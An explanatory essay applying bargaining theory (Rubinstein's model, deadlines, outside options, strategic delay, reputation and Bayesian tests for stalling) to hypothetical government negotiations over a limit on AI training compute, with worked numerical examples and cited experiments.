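The formula doesn't predict a gap as wide as 83 to 21 per cent in this experiment, because the 25 per cent risk of termination made everyone impatient, whatever their payment schedule. If the students valued money a week later at 99 per cent of its present value, and a month is four weeks, the formula gives opening demands of about 60 per cent for the weekly side and 55 per cent for the monthly side. Kim and colleagues could not observe the students' real discount factors, so this is only a rough check. The actual gap of two points suggests that patience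 had perhaps half the predicted effect, with many students settling for an equal split instead.

In another treatment, the researchers added a week to every payment, including those for immediate agreement. Students with weekly delays and those with monthly delays then both asked for 53.2 per cent on average, and the main test no longer showed an advantage for patience. The advantage appeared only among offers that demanded more than half.

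A third treatment gave both students weekly delays but made one of them wait an extra week for any payment. The students who had to wait longer asked for 53.3 per cent and their opponents for 51.9 per cent, though under standard discounting the extra week should make no difference. Kim and colleagues attribute this to present bias, a special impatience for money that is available at once. Someone who can't be paid today anyway has less reason to settle quickly.

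Earlier experiments found weaker effects of patience. According to Kim and colleagues, the only previous bargaining experiment with real delays in payment was Manzini's in 2001. She measured people's discount factors and told the first proposers how patient their opponents were. She paid participants the next day if they agreed immediately and a month later if agreement was delayed. Opening offers were almost unrelated to the opponent's patience. Kim and colleagues also measured patience directly in part of their sample and found that it poorly predicted what people demanded. Other researchers have imitated impatience by shrinking the sum after each refusal. In the best known of these experiments, by Ochs and Roth in 1989, the effects were also small because proposers stayed near an equal split. But Heggedal and McKay repeated the weekly and monthly design in 2024 with a fixed limit of two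 or three rounds and again found an advantage for the patient side.

The experiments support the direction of the effect Rubinstein predicted much better than its size. How far they apply to governments is uncertain, because students dividing $50 have an obvious fair split, whereas two states with 10 million and 2 million chips could call either equal totals or equal percentage cuts fair. With no single equal split to settle on, governments might move further towards the patient side's terms, though nobody has tested this.

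### Reserves as a deadline

Rubinstein's game can go on forever, but a real party may run out of money or political support. A party that has 12 units of reserves and spends 3 a round has to settle within four rounds. The landlord whose savings covered five months of low rent was in the same position. In the simplest case, the talks end for both sides when either runs out of reserves, so the party with fewer rounds left sets the deadline.

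Segev, David and Lazar (2008), in *Some Have a Talent for Bargaining and Some Don't*, apply a rule of this kind to shop sales. A buyer can reject a limited number of offers, a seller can make a limited number, and the haggling ends when the lower limit is reached. In the 76 sales conversations they observed, buyers accepted the first offer in 37 and walked away in 26. They infer that most people can sustain only one offer, though some of the buyers who left may have found the price too high.

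To predict the terms under a known deadline, an analyst starts with the last round and works back to the first, a method called backward induction. *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides (Osborne 2018), applies it to a two-round game. In round two the proposer can demand everything, because refusal would leave the responder with nothing. In round one, the other side therefore has to offer that proposer what the full amount in round two is worth today. If the round-two proposer's discount factor is 0.80, it will accept 80 out of 100 in round one and no less.

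The table applies the same steps to a negotiation with four rounds, a surplus of 100 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.80. The rows start with the last round because it determines all the others.

| Round | If the patient side makes the last offer | Patient side gets | If the impatient side makes the last offer | Patient side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Patient side proposes | 100 | Impatient side proposes | 0 |
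| 3 | Impatient side proposes | 95 | Patient side proposes | 20 |
| 2 | Patient side proposes | 96 | Impatient side proposes | 19 |
| 1 | Impatient side proposes | 91.2 | Patient side proposes | 35.2 |

When the patient side has the last offer, it would get 100 in round four, so it accepts 0.95 × 100 = 95 in round three, leaving 5 for the impatient side. To the impatient side, getting 5 in round three is worth 4 in round two, so the patient side offers 4 in round two and keeps 96. In round one the impatient side therefore has to offer 0.95 × 96 = 91.2, and the patient side accepts.

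If the impatient side has the last offer, it accepts 80 in round three, and the patient side keeps 20. Waiting for those 20 is worth 19 to the patient side in round two, so it accepts 19 then and the impatient side keeps 81. In round one, the patient side has to offer 0.80 × 81 = 64.8 and keeps 35.2. The patient side is equally patient in both cases, but it gets 56 points less when it doesn't have the last offer.

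The order of offers can therefore outweigh patience, at least over a few rounds, but the effect weakens as rounds are added. If the impatient side still makes the last offer, the patient side gets 46.8 with six rounds, 55.5 with eight and 78 with twenty. Doubling the reserves from 12 to 24 would extend the talks from four rounds to eight and raise the patient side's share of the surplus from about a third to more than half. The patient side would want this extra time even if it came from its rival's reserves.

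Adding one round can have a much larger effect, because it may change who makes the last offer. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2006) gives the general formula for two equally patient parties. With a discount factor of 0.9, the side that proposes first gets 91 per cent with three rounds but 18 per cent with four. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if the parties don't discount at all, the last proposer takes everything, however many rounds there are. They also show that with no deadline but some discounting, a party that makes all the offers gets the whole surplus, even if the other is almost perfectly patient.

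People rarely demand nearly everything, even when they make the only offer. Osborne and Rubinstein report that in experiments with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, about half the subjects proposed $50 each and only about 11 per cent offered the other person $0 or $1. They suggest that people care about fairness and refuse insulting offers. A government might also refuse an offer of almost nothing to protect its reputation. Governments don't take strict turns making offers, and both may think they can make one more. The calculation also assumes that both sides know the deadline, which they often don't. The 91.2 and 35.2 are best read as a warning to find out who would control the final draft.

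### Outside options

A party can also threaten to leave the talks. Its *outside option*, as economists call it, is the best result it could get by leaving. In talks on a compute limit, that would be the continued race, so the value of the outside option is the disagreement payoff.

In Rubinstein's game, an outside option matters only if it is worth more than the share a side would get by bargaining. When the patient side proposes first, it offers the impatient side 16.7 out of 100. If the impatient side could get 10 by leaving, its threat to leave would be empty, because it would do better by staying. For the same reason, improving its outside option from 5 to 15 would not change the offer. If the impatient side could get 30 by leaving, the patient side would have to offer 30.

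The interim payoff affects the terms even when no one is considering leaving. *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining* (Barth 1991) models this with a firm, a union and a strike fund. During a strike, the firm earns nothing and the workers live on the fund. In an illustration of the model, the firm makes the first offer, the income to be divided is worth 100, both sides have a discount factor of 0.9 per round, and the workers could get 50 elsewhere. They would get 63.2 if a fund paid them 3 a round forever, and 50 if there were no fund.

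A fund that eventually runs out gives a result between those two. Here the talks can continue after the money has gone, but from then on the workers can do no better than their outside option. Working back from that point gives these wages:

| Strike fund | Rounds it lasts at 3 a round | Agreed wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.0 |
| 12 | 4 | 54.5 |
| 36 | 12 | 59.4 |
| Inexhaustible | No limit | 63.2 |

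The workers never spend the fund, because the firm makes an acceptable offer in the first round. The fund raises their wage just by making a strike believable. Limited reserves also change the rule about outside options. If workers with a fund of 12 could get 55 elsewhere instead of 50, they would get 57.8 from the firm instead of 54.5, although both bargains are better than leaving. Barth's formula gives the outside option more weight the sooner the reserves run out.

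An analyst of compute talks can decide which payoff to estimate first by considering how long a government could keep negotiating. If it could continue for years, its payoff during the talks would matter most, including any gains from new chips. Its prospects in an unrestricted race would matter more if its money or support would last only a few months, even if it did not want to return to such a race.

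Outcomes are harder to predict when both parties have outside options. Ponsati and Sakovics (1998), in *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options*, let either party walk out after a refusal and found a continuous range of possible outcomes, some with significant delay, even when walking out was worth nothing. Competition can have a similar effect. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can choose between two buyers. If the object is worth 100 to one and 40 to the other, the usual rule predicts a sale to the first buyer at 50. They find that when everyone is very patient, any price from 50 to 100 is possible, and so is delay that reduces the value of the deal. Either government could walk out of talks on a compute limit or look for other partners, so the usual rule is only a starting point for predicting the terms.

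### Why the parties should settle at once

The parties always agree on the first offer in Rubinstein's game, in Barth's example and in the game with a known deadline. A government's interim payoff, reserves and place in the order of offers affect what it gets, but when everything is known and promises are binding, these factors usually give it no reason to wait.

Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total today but only 90 next month, measured in today's value. One side expects to get 60 of the 90 and would gain another 4 from chips it installs during the month, so waiting is worth 64 to it. The other expects the remaining 30 but would lose 10 by waiting, so waiting is worth 20. Together they need 84 to settle now, and a deal today provides 100. If they split it 72 to 28, each gets 8 more than it would by waiting.

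The side that gains 4 a month can still use its position to refuse any offer below 64, and its rival should be willing to concede that much. The same applies to the tripling follower, whose ratio would rise from 0.20 to 0.30 after a year of talks. The leader could offer most of that increase in a treaty signed today, or compensate the follower in another way, such as relaxing export controls, and both would avoid a year of racing. A state that gains from delay should therefore get better terms, but the agreement should not come any later.

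This argument holds only if delay leaves the two sides worse off in total. In the example, they lose 16 between them by waiting, because the deal loses 10 and the interim losses exceed the interim gains by 6. If the first side's new chips brought it 24 instead of 4, the two would need 104 between them to sign today. The deal is worth only 100, so both could do better by waiting. Barth found the same possibility in his strike model, but thought it unrealistic because supporters would have to pay strikers more than the strike cost the two sides. Compute talks could meet the condition more easily. Two governments that both earned a lot from new data centres, and saw little danger in them, might rationally let the talks drag on. They would not count the losses of other countries, which would bear part of any risk.

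Delay can also occur when waiting destroys value and both sides are fully informed. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* examines talks in which interim payoffs depend on what each party does between offers. If the parties are patient enough, these talks can have several equilibria, some with delay. Compute talks fit this description closely, since each government would choose how fast to build while it negotiated.

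Osborne and Rubinstein describe a game in which expectations alone can prevent a deal. Only one party makes offers, there is no deadline, and neither party discounts the future. In one equilibrium, the party making offers demands everything in every round, and the other refuses. The second party would take any softer offer as a sign of weakness and hold out for the whole surplus, so the first never makes one, and they never agree. This equilibrium disappears if the parties discount the future at all, so it is weak evidence that governments losing something each month would delay for long.

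Differences in patience can give the parties another reason to wait. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model with Different Time Preferences*, Houba and Wen (2006) show that the parties may be able to trade over time, with the impatient one taking its gains early and the patient one taking more later. In *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, Houba and Wen (2007) add that an immediate agreement may then not be the most efficient outcome. An impatient government might, for instance, accept a lower compute limit later in return for a few more months of building.

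The students in the Irvine experiment came fairly close to the prediction. About 75 per cent of pairs agreed on the first offer and about 90 per cent agreed before the game was cut off, after an average of 1.3 rounds. The students knew the size of the surplus and each other's payment schedule, and the researchers enforced every deal. Kim and colleagues take the failed opening offers as a sign that the students were still unsure about each other's preferences. Governments negotiating a compute limit would know much less about each other, and no outside authority could make them keep their promises.

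## Why a party stalls instead of settling, and how to tell

Two governments negotiating over a compute limit would probably not settle on the first offer. Each would have to guess how badly the other needed a deal and whether it would keep one, and they might disagree about which of them would be stronger in a year. Any of these problems can make it rational to wait, even when waiting leaves the two worse off in total. Some governments join talks with no wish to finish them. Other delays have honest causes, such as nobody yet knowing how to find hidden chips. The other side sees postponed meetings and unanswered drafts in every case, so to tell the causes apart it needs to know what other signs each would produce.

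### Waiting to show strength

A government that badly needs a treaty has a reason to claim that it doesn't, so its rival will discount the claim. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987) shows that waiting can be more convincing. In its model, each party chooses how long to wait before replying. A party that expects a large gain from the deal loses more by waiting, so a party that waits gives evidence that it expects a small one.

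Suppose a treaty is worth 100 points to a frightened government and 40 to a relaxed one. The rival can't tell which it faces, and asks for concessions worth half of what it thinks the government would gain, so 50 from a frightened government and 20 from a relaxed one. A frightened government can settle today and keep 50, or pretend to be relaxed and keep 80 later. To show that it really is relaxed, a government has to wait until 80 later is worth no more than 50 now, because before then a frightened one would gain by copying it. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, that takes just over nine months. The delay reduces the present value of the relaxed government's gain from 20 to 12.5, but that is still better than conceding 50 for a treaty worth 40.

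With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the same proof takes almost four years, because patient governments lose so little each month that a short wait proves nothing. Faster diplomacy would not shorten the delay much. Admati and Perry found that some delay remains even as the minimum time between offers shrinks.

Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, extended the idea to a buyer and a seller who are each unsure what the deal is worth to the other. At first both wait. The longer the silence lasts, the smaller each thinks the possible gain is, since a party with much to gain would have spoken by now. Eventually the less patient one makes an offer that reveals how much it needs the deal. The other accepts, or waits longer and makes a counter-offer, which the first accepts immediately. If any deal would benefit both, they reach one after at most two offers.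 Cramton stresses that this is only one of a continuum of equilibria, so it illustrates how rational parties might behave and isn't a prediction.

In compute talks, this pattern would look like months of empty meetings, followed by a serious offer and a settlement soon after. The government with the least to gain from a limit would wait the longest. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* shows that a seller can do worse by having another place to sell, because a buyer who needs the good less can then no longer wait long enough to prove it, and buyers who need it more no longer all accept at once. Similarly, a government that keeps threatening to leave the talks and race might make it harder to tell how much its rival needs a limit.

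Uncertainty about how badly a party needs a deal explains the first year of delay better than the fifth. Powell (2006) makes a similar point about long wars in *War as a Commitment Problem*, citing James Fearon's observation that after a few years of an insurgency both sides usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve. Governments that had negotiated over compute for years would also have learned a lot about each other, so an analyst would need another explanation for their failure to settle.

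### A reputation for never yielding

A government can also gain by seeming unable to compromise. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two parties, each of which is probably strategic but has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning that it always makes the same demand and refuses anything less. A strategic party can imitate an obstinate one. If it offers a compromise, it reveals that it is strategic, and in equilibrium it then concedes the rest almost immediately. Each party therefore repeats its opening demand and waits for the other to give in, which economists call a *war of attrition*.

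The speed at which they give in follows from a short calculation, which Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, sets out. State A demands a share *a* of the surplus and state B demands *b*, and the two add up to more than the whole. If A gives in, it keeps 1 − *b*. If B gives in first, A gets *a*, which is *a* + *b* − 1 more. By holding out for another month, A loses a little of the value of the share it could already have had. That loss is A's monthly discount rate, *r*, times 1 − *b*. (A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a rate of about 1 per cent.) The possible gain from holding out just covers the loss when

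*B's chance of giving in each month = r × (1 − b) / (a + b − 1)*

If B's chance of giving in were always higher than this, A would never give in, and B would gain nothing by waiting. If it were always lower, A would give in at once. In equilibrium, B gives in at this rate, and A gives in at the rate that leaves B indifferent between waiting and giving in.

If both states demand 60 per cent and have discount rates of 1 per cent a month, each gives in at a rate of 0.01 × 0.4 / 0.2, or 2 per cent a month. They then have an even chance of settling within about 17 months. If both demand 70 per cent, each gives in at only 0.75 per cent a month, and it takes nearly four years to reach an even chance of settling. Larger demands lengthen the contest because each side gains more by winning and loses less by delaying a concession.

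Suppose each state also starts with a 10 per cent chance of being obstinate. Only strategic states ever give in, so the longer a rival holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. In the 60 per cent example, that probability rises to 16 per cent after two years and 33 per cent after five. If both states are still holding out after about nine and a half years, both are certain to be obstinate and neither will ever give in. The chance of this happening is 1 per cent.

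A difference in patience mostly affects the chance that one side gives in on the first day. If A's discount rate is 2 per cent instead of 1, perhaps because it sees a monthly risk of catastrophe that B does not, A gives in immediately with a probability of 68 per cent. That probability rises to 90 per cent if the chance of obstinacy on each side is 1 per cent instead of 10. Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as obstinate parties become very rare. If the parties also have a wide range of demands to choose from, they divide the surplus in inverse proportion to their discount rates. A would get one third, the same share as under Rubinstein's formula. Once both sides have stated their demands, the order of offers makes no difference as long as each can make offers often, whereas it mattered a great deal when talks had a known last round.

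*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tested the model in a laboratory by introducing obstinate bargainers, and found that subjects imitated them. A public vow could create the same doubt about whether a head of government will give in. Trump's declared opposition to "globalist regulation" of AI would make signing a compute limit more embarrassing for him, which might help him if he ever negotiated one.

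In such a contest, both governments would repeat their demands unchanged until one suddenly accepted the other's. Gradual concessions suggest a different reason for the delay. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models parties that can always back down but face a larger penalty the further they retreat. A demand that leaves the opponent little room makes the opponent more likely to stand firm. When these parties delay, they can start with extreme demands and soften them over time.

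### Growing stronger during the talks

The previous section suggested that a state losing ground could get an early agreement by offering its rival most of what the rival would gain by waiting. For this to work, the rival has to believe the offer will last, and the state making it has to believe the rival won't come back for more. But the rival will soon be strong enough to demand a better treaty, so its promise not to reopen this one is hard to believe.

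Powell works this out for war, and an all-out AI race might follow the same logic. Suppose a race would destroy 20 per cent of the benefits that two states could otherwise share, and the winner would take the rest. State A has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, so it can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 out of 100 by racing now. It expects that chance to fall to 40 per cent next year. State B could then expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 by racing and would accept nothing less, which leaves A at most 52. If both states are patient, A does better to race now, although a lasting agreement would save the 20 that the race destroys.

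If A's chance fell only to 50 per cent, B could later insist on no more than 40, which would leave A up to 60. That is better for A than racing. The limit in this example is a fall of 25 percentage points. In general, Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two states save by not fighting. His model has no hidden information, so more openness about each side's chips would not solve the problem.

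Monteiro and Debs (2018) write in *An Economic Theory of War* that the models of Fearon and Powell predict a rising state will avoid war so that its power can keep growing. In compute talks, a rising state would keep meeting but put off signing. A declining state would want to sign quickly if it trusted the treaty and walk out if it didn't. Tingley points out that the more a declining party values the future, the stronger its incentive to choose the wasteful option now.

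Observers should therefore watch what the two sides argue about. If the main problem is hidden need, they will mostly argue about the numbers. If it is shifting power, they will argue about how long the treaty lasts, when either side may withdraw or ask for a review, and what each can do if the other breaks its word. Either side could be the rising state. Current chip production suggests that the American lead will grow over the next two years. If so, Beijing would have more reason to doubt an American promise than Washington would have to doubt a Chinese one.

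Some concessions themselves shift power. If Washington relaxed its export controls in return for a Chinese signature, China would have more chips the next time the two disagreed. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which a state gives up territory that also makes its rival stronger. The states keep agreeing as long as each concession shifts power only slightly, but they fight if one concession shifts it enough, which in the example above would again be 25 percentage points. By this reasoning, Washington might release a few thousand chips at a time but refuse to let China buy ASML's most advanced machines.

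### Fighting over terms that will last

A treaty that both sides expect to keep can take longer to negotiate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that governments first have to agree on terms and then have to stop each other from cheating. Cheating is easier to prevent when governments care about the distant future, because a government that cheats today would lose years of cooperation. But better terms would also benefit these governments for years, so they hold out longer to get those terms.

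Fearon uses a war of attrition between two possible treaties. State 1 gets *x* a year under the treaty it prefers and *y* under the other, state 2 gets what is left of 1, and the lack of a treaty costs them *c1* and *c2* a year. If they don't agree immediately, the average time until one gives in is

*(x − y) / (r × [1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])*

In his example, each state gets 1 a year from the treaty it prefers, 0 from the other, and loses 5 a year without a treaty. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the average delay is one year, and the states settle within the first year about 63 per cent of the time. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the average delay doubles, and the chance of settling in the first year falls to 39 per cent. The delay is shorter if the states lose more without a treaty, or if the two treaties are closer in value.

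The delay also shortens if the benefits of cooperation will soon run out. A five-to-one compute ratio meant to hold for decades would be worth a long fight, but it would be worth much less if algorithmic progress was going to make it irrelevant in two years. Compute limits could therefore be easier to settle because they go out of date quickly. Negotiators who were holding out for better terms would agree fairly easily on inspections and the need for a limit but remain stuck on the shares.

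Fearon's result partly depends on there being only two treaties to choose from. Real governments can compromise between the two, and he concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer about delay when compromise is possible. In some models the parties compromise almost at once, and in others tough parties still hold out to show that they are tough. He defends the simpler version by arguing that governments often have to build a coalition at home before they can make a new offer, so they may have only a few offers to make.

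### Using the talks for something else

Some governments gain more from talks than they would from a treaty. The political scientist Fred Iklé calls such gains side effects in *How Nations Negotiate*. They include learning what the other side can do and influencing people who aren't in the room. New Paradigms Forum's *International Negotiations* adds that talks can show the public at home or abroad that a government wants a peaceful solution, whether or not it expects one. A government under pressure to do something about AI could relieve much of that pressure by attending talks.

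*False Negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2013) studies the extreme case, in which a party negotiates without intending to reach an agreement. Under the paper's definition, such a party gains more by stalling until an outside change considerably improves its position. It also tries to keep the talks going, because walking away could endanger that position.

Suppose a follower expects to get 30 per cent of the surplus today but 50 per cent in ten months, when a new memory factory opens. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, it should refuse anything below 45 per cent. The leader doesn't know about the factory and offers 35 per cent, which it considers generous. The follower can't explain its refusal without revealing its plan, so it asks for another technical meeting. The leader could stall in the same way while waiting for a larger data centre to open.

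A party that negotiates only to delay would seem cooperative. It would attend every meeting, propose working groups and quickly repair any quarrel that threatened to end the talks, but no draft would include numbers. The schedules it proposed might reveal more than its position on the treaty, especially if they all ran just past the same date. For talks that began now, plausible dates would include January 2029, when Trump's term ends, and the date when Chinese memory production was due to expand. A coincidence of dates would be weak evidence of stalling, because an honest government would also take an American election into account.

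### Expecting to be proved right

Delay can also arise when neither side hides anything or doubts the other's word. Suppose the two governments disagree about whether Chinese memory makers will meet their targets in the next six months. The follower expects them to succeed, and thinks the leader will then have to offer it 70 per cent of the surplus. The leader expects them to fail, and thinks it will then get 70 per cent itself. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, a surplus of 100 received in six months is worth about 94 today, so each side expects waiting to bring it about 66. They cannot settle today because together they would need about 132 and the surplus is only 100.

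Even a smaller disagreement would make the governments in this example wait, as long as the shares they expect add up to more than about 106 per cent. At least one of them must be wrong, but neither can persuade the other until the production figures arrive. They should then reach a deal quickly.

Two governments that each expect the figures to favour them would probably both seem relaxed about the delay. They might also agree on what evidence would settle the argument, such as a chip count or the next Chinese model's results on a particular set of tests. A government that is sincere about its forecast should be willing to sign a treaty whose limits depend on those figures. If it refuses, it may be less confident than it claims, or it may not trust anyone to do the counting.

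### Honest reasons for delay

A party may be stalling because inspections aren't ready, since the terms of a treaty can depend on how well they will work. Fearon gives the condition under which neither side gains by cheating. In one example, a treaty gives each state a benefit of 0.5 a year. Secret cheating brings a state 20 a year until the other side finds out, after which the treaty breaks down and the cheater loses 1 a year. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the treaty holds if each state can detect and answer cheating within about nine months. If the treaty gives one state 0.8 and the other 0.2, the limit falls to about seven months, because the second state has less to lose by cheating. A negotiator who won't discuss shares until the inspectors have tested their methods could therefore be sincere.

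Inspection itself can also be dangerous. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security, but he leaves that risk out of his own model. An inspector who confirms how many chips a data centre holds may also learn where it is vulnerable. Officials who refuse access for this reason may have nothing to hide about compute.

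Ministries also often disagree. The US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to rented chips six days after the Treasury Secretary's speech on AI talks with China. Beijing could reasonably have read this as bad faith or as two departments doing different jobs. The ordinary causes of slow negotiations that Fearon lists include the time it takes to build a coalition at home, the complexity of the subject, and scientific disagreement about what a policy would do.

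Governments negotiating over AI would disagree severely about the science, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and each side will have test results that the other has not seen. Taking more time to compare this evidence could improve the treaty, but waiting for the other side to give in only reduces the benefits left to divide.

Fearon predicts that if governments doubt they can enforce any agreement, they will discuss how to make enforcement possible, sign something vague, or not bargain at all. The American and Chinese agenda in 2026 fits this prediction well, with its dialogue, incident channel and Chinese interest in a shared vocabulary. The lack of a compute limit on the agenda is therefore only weak evidence that either government is stalling.

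### Signs that fit both readings

Sending delegates with vague instructions helps a government stall, because nobody can press them to accept anything, but a government whose ministries are still arguing would do the same. New preconditions are also ambiguous. A side that suddenly insists on counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad may want to restart the argument, or it may have noticed a real gap in the treaty. Requests for more study are the weakest evidence of stalling, since anyone who wanted a limit to work would make several.

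The details of a request for more time can help a little in judging whether it is honest. An honest request should name the problem and the result that would solve it, and the government making it should be willing to pay for the work and share the findings. But a stalling government can learn to write such requests, and an honest one may be too disorganised to do so.

Offering an interim freeze can help show whether a government is stalling, in a way that is hard to fake. Both sides would stop adding compute while inspection methods were studied, and either could resume if the talks failed. A government that wants six months to test those methods would still get them, but one that wants the time to build data centres would lose its reason to delay. Refusal is the strongest evidence of stalling when the freeze imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, because an honest government then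 has few other reasons to refuse.

A party that isn't stalling may still have reasons to refuse a temporary freeze. A follower may fear that the freeze will become permanent and keep it behind. Either side may doubt that it could check the other's compliance, which is the problem the study was meant to solve. A party that accepts the freeze may still be stalling, because a freeze removes only some of the reasons to stall.

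| Reason for delay | Would an interim freeze remove the gain from waiting? | Likely answer to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that it needs little | No, waiting would still be a signal | Uncertain, since a quick yes may look eager |
| Reputation for never yielding | No | Refusal if the freeze looks like a concession |
| Growing stronger | Mostly, if the strength comes from new chips | Refusal |
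| Better terms in a lasting treaty | No | Acceptance is possible |
| False negotiation | Yes if it is waiting for its own chips, no if it is waiting for an election | Depends on what it is waiting for |
| Expecting to be proved right | Only if the freeze stops the event that would settle the argument | Acceptance if the evidence will arrive anyway |
| Honest delay | There is no such gain to remove | Acceptance, unless it can't check compliance or fears a permanent freeze |

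A government that only wants to show it needs little from a deal might not have to wait. Bac (2000), in *Signaling bargaining power*, finds that a strong buyer can sometimes prove its strength by offering to buy only part of the good. By analogy, such a government could offer a narrow deal, such as a halt to the very largest training runs. Bac's result applies to goods that the buyer uses up. When the good is durable and the buyer is patient, a strong buyer signals by delaying instead. A permanent treaty is more like a durable good, so a government that refused every partial deal might still be signalling strength.

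### Putting a number on the suspicion

An analyst can combine several weak signs with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. The analyst needs a starting probability that the government is stalling and, for each sign, estimates of how often it would appear if the government were stalling and if it were not. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose the analyst starts with a 40 per cent probability that the other side is stalling and offers an interim freeze. She expects 90 per cent of stalling governments and 50 per cent of honest ones to refuse it. In 100 similar negotiations, 36 of the 40 stalling governments would refuse, and so would 30 of the 60 honest ones. A refusal therefore raises the probability that the other side is stalling from 40 per cent to about 55 per cent (36 / 66).

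She then learns that the government's delegates have no authority to agree to anything. She expects this from 70 per cent of stalling governments and 35 per cent of honest ones. That would be about 25 of the 36 stalling governments and 10.5 of the 30 honest ones, so the probability that this government is stalling rises to 71 per cent.

On these numbers, powerless delegates are slightly stronger evidence of stalling than a refused freeze. The freeze is still the better test, because acceptance would lower the probability of stalling from 40 to 12 per cent, while delegates with full authority would lower it only to 24. This is because only 4 of the 40 stalling governments would accept a freeze, against 30 of the 60 honest ones. She could also make a refusal more informative by making the freeze easier to accept. If only 20 per cent of honest governments would turn it down, a refusal alone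 would raise the probability to 75 per cent. A request for more study would raise it only to 43 per cent, because she might expect one from 80 per cent of stalling governments and 70 per cent of honest ones.

The 71 per cent figure assumes that the two signs are independent once she knows whether the government is stalling. They may not be, because feuding ministries could keep an honest government both from approving a freeze and from giving its delegates authority. If 60 per cent of the honest governments that refused a freeze also sent powerless delegates, instead of 35 per cent, the two signs together would put the probability of stalling at only 58 per cent. Further signs would add little if they all came from the same quarrel in Beijing or Washington.

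The result also depends on the starting probability. An analyst who began at 20 per cent and used the original estimates would end at 47 per cent, so two advisers could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether stalling was more likely than not. The rival may also know it is being tested. If it could secretly keep building, it might accept the freeze to look honest, and its acceptance would then be much weaker evidence.

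Even at 71 per cent, there is a 29 per cent chance that the other side is honest. An accusation might force a stalling government to make a real offer, but it could also end talks with an honest one, or strengthen the officials there who had opposed the talks from the start. If a false accusation would do four times as much harm as a correct one would do good, the analyst should be at least 80 per cent sure before she recommends making one. At 71 per cent, she should recommend it only if the harm would be less than about 2.4 times the good. Until she is sure enough, she could offer a freeze on easier terms or ask privately what the delegates would need to sign. Either would do less harm if she turned out to be wrong.

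## What a deadline does to a negotiation

A government that suspects its rival of stalling may be tempted to set a deadline and refuse to negotiate past it. Negotiators often settle just before time runs out, a pattern economists call the *deadline effect*. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites Williams's sample of civil lawsuits, in which 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 per cent on the day itself. Cramton and Tracy (1992) examined 5,002 American labour negotiations and found that 31 per cent settled at the deadline.

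The labour figure is lower partly because it counts only deals at the deadline itself, not those in the month before. Talks can also continue after a contract expires, while the workers strike or carry on under the old terms, as the baker did. A trial is harder to ignore because a judge will impose a result.

Neither figure proves that a deadline produces deals. Some of the lawsuits might have settled months earlier without a trial date to wait for. A government that wants a compute limit by June needs to know whether a deadline would make a deal more likely, or only delay it until the last week of June and change who gets what.

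### Kinds of deadline

A *shared* deadline ends the talks for both sides, while a *one-sided* deadline comes from one party's own situation, such as an election or reserves about to run out. A deadline is *known* if both sides know the date and *hidden* if only the party facing it does.

Some deadlines are *fixed by events*, as when a constitution ends a president's term. Others are *chosen*, as when a minister announces that talks must finish by 30 June. Deadlines also differ in whether they can be moved. A *firm* deadline ends the talks, while an *extendable* one can be postponed by someone with the power to do so. Chosen deadlines are usually easier to extend, but a legislature could write 30 June into law and then refuse to change it.

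These properties matter more than the time left. Two governments with six months to go might settle early, wait until the last night or ignore the date, depending on the kind of deadline they faced.

### Whether to reveal a deadline

Suppose state A has to reach a deal by month 3, because its parliament won't ratify anything after that, and state B doesn't know this. B demands 70 per cent of the surplus and plans to come down to 50 over a year. By month 3 it has come down only to 65, and A has to take 35 or nothing. If B had known about the deadline, it would have had a reason to reach 50 by month 3, since it too would lose the deal if they hadn't agreed by then.

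Moore (2004) points out in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* that one side's final deadline ends any negotiation for both sides. In his experiments, disclosing the deadline helped the party under pressure, though people usually expect the opposite. Reviewing earlier research in *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline*, Bannikova, Dery and colleagues (2021) note that negotiators are convinced, contrary to theory, that revealing a deadline will hurt them.

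Gino and Moore later tested whether this also holds for weak negotiators. The experiment in *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* varied the time pressure, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's alternatives to a deal were. Negotiators did better by revealing their deadlines whether their alternatives were good or bad. This evidence needs caution because other researchers have accused Gino of falsifying data in several other papers, which she denies. In *Living #140*, a 2024 note on their 2008 paper about deadlines, Moore stated that Gino had run the study and collected and analysed the data. The note is part of a project that Gino's co-authors set up after the accusations. Moore does not say in it that anything is wrong with this study, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence than the original.

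The theoretical case for disclosing a deadline is clearer. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) models two parties with firm, secret deadlines. Any offer to share the surplus suggests that the party making it is short of time, so the other side refuses and waits for more. In the only equilibrium, both wait until the first deadline arrives, and the party that faces it then concedes everything. If A's deadline is in month 3 and B's is in month 8, A gets nothing. If A could prove its deadline to B in advance, B would know that the talks would end for both in month 3 and could no longer win by waiting until month 8.

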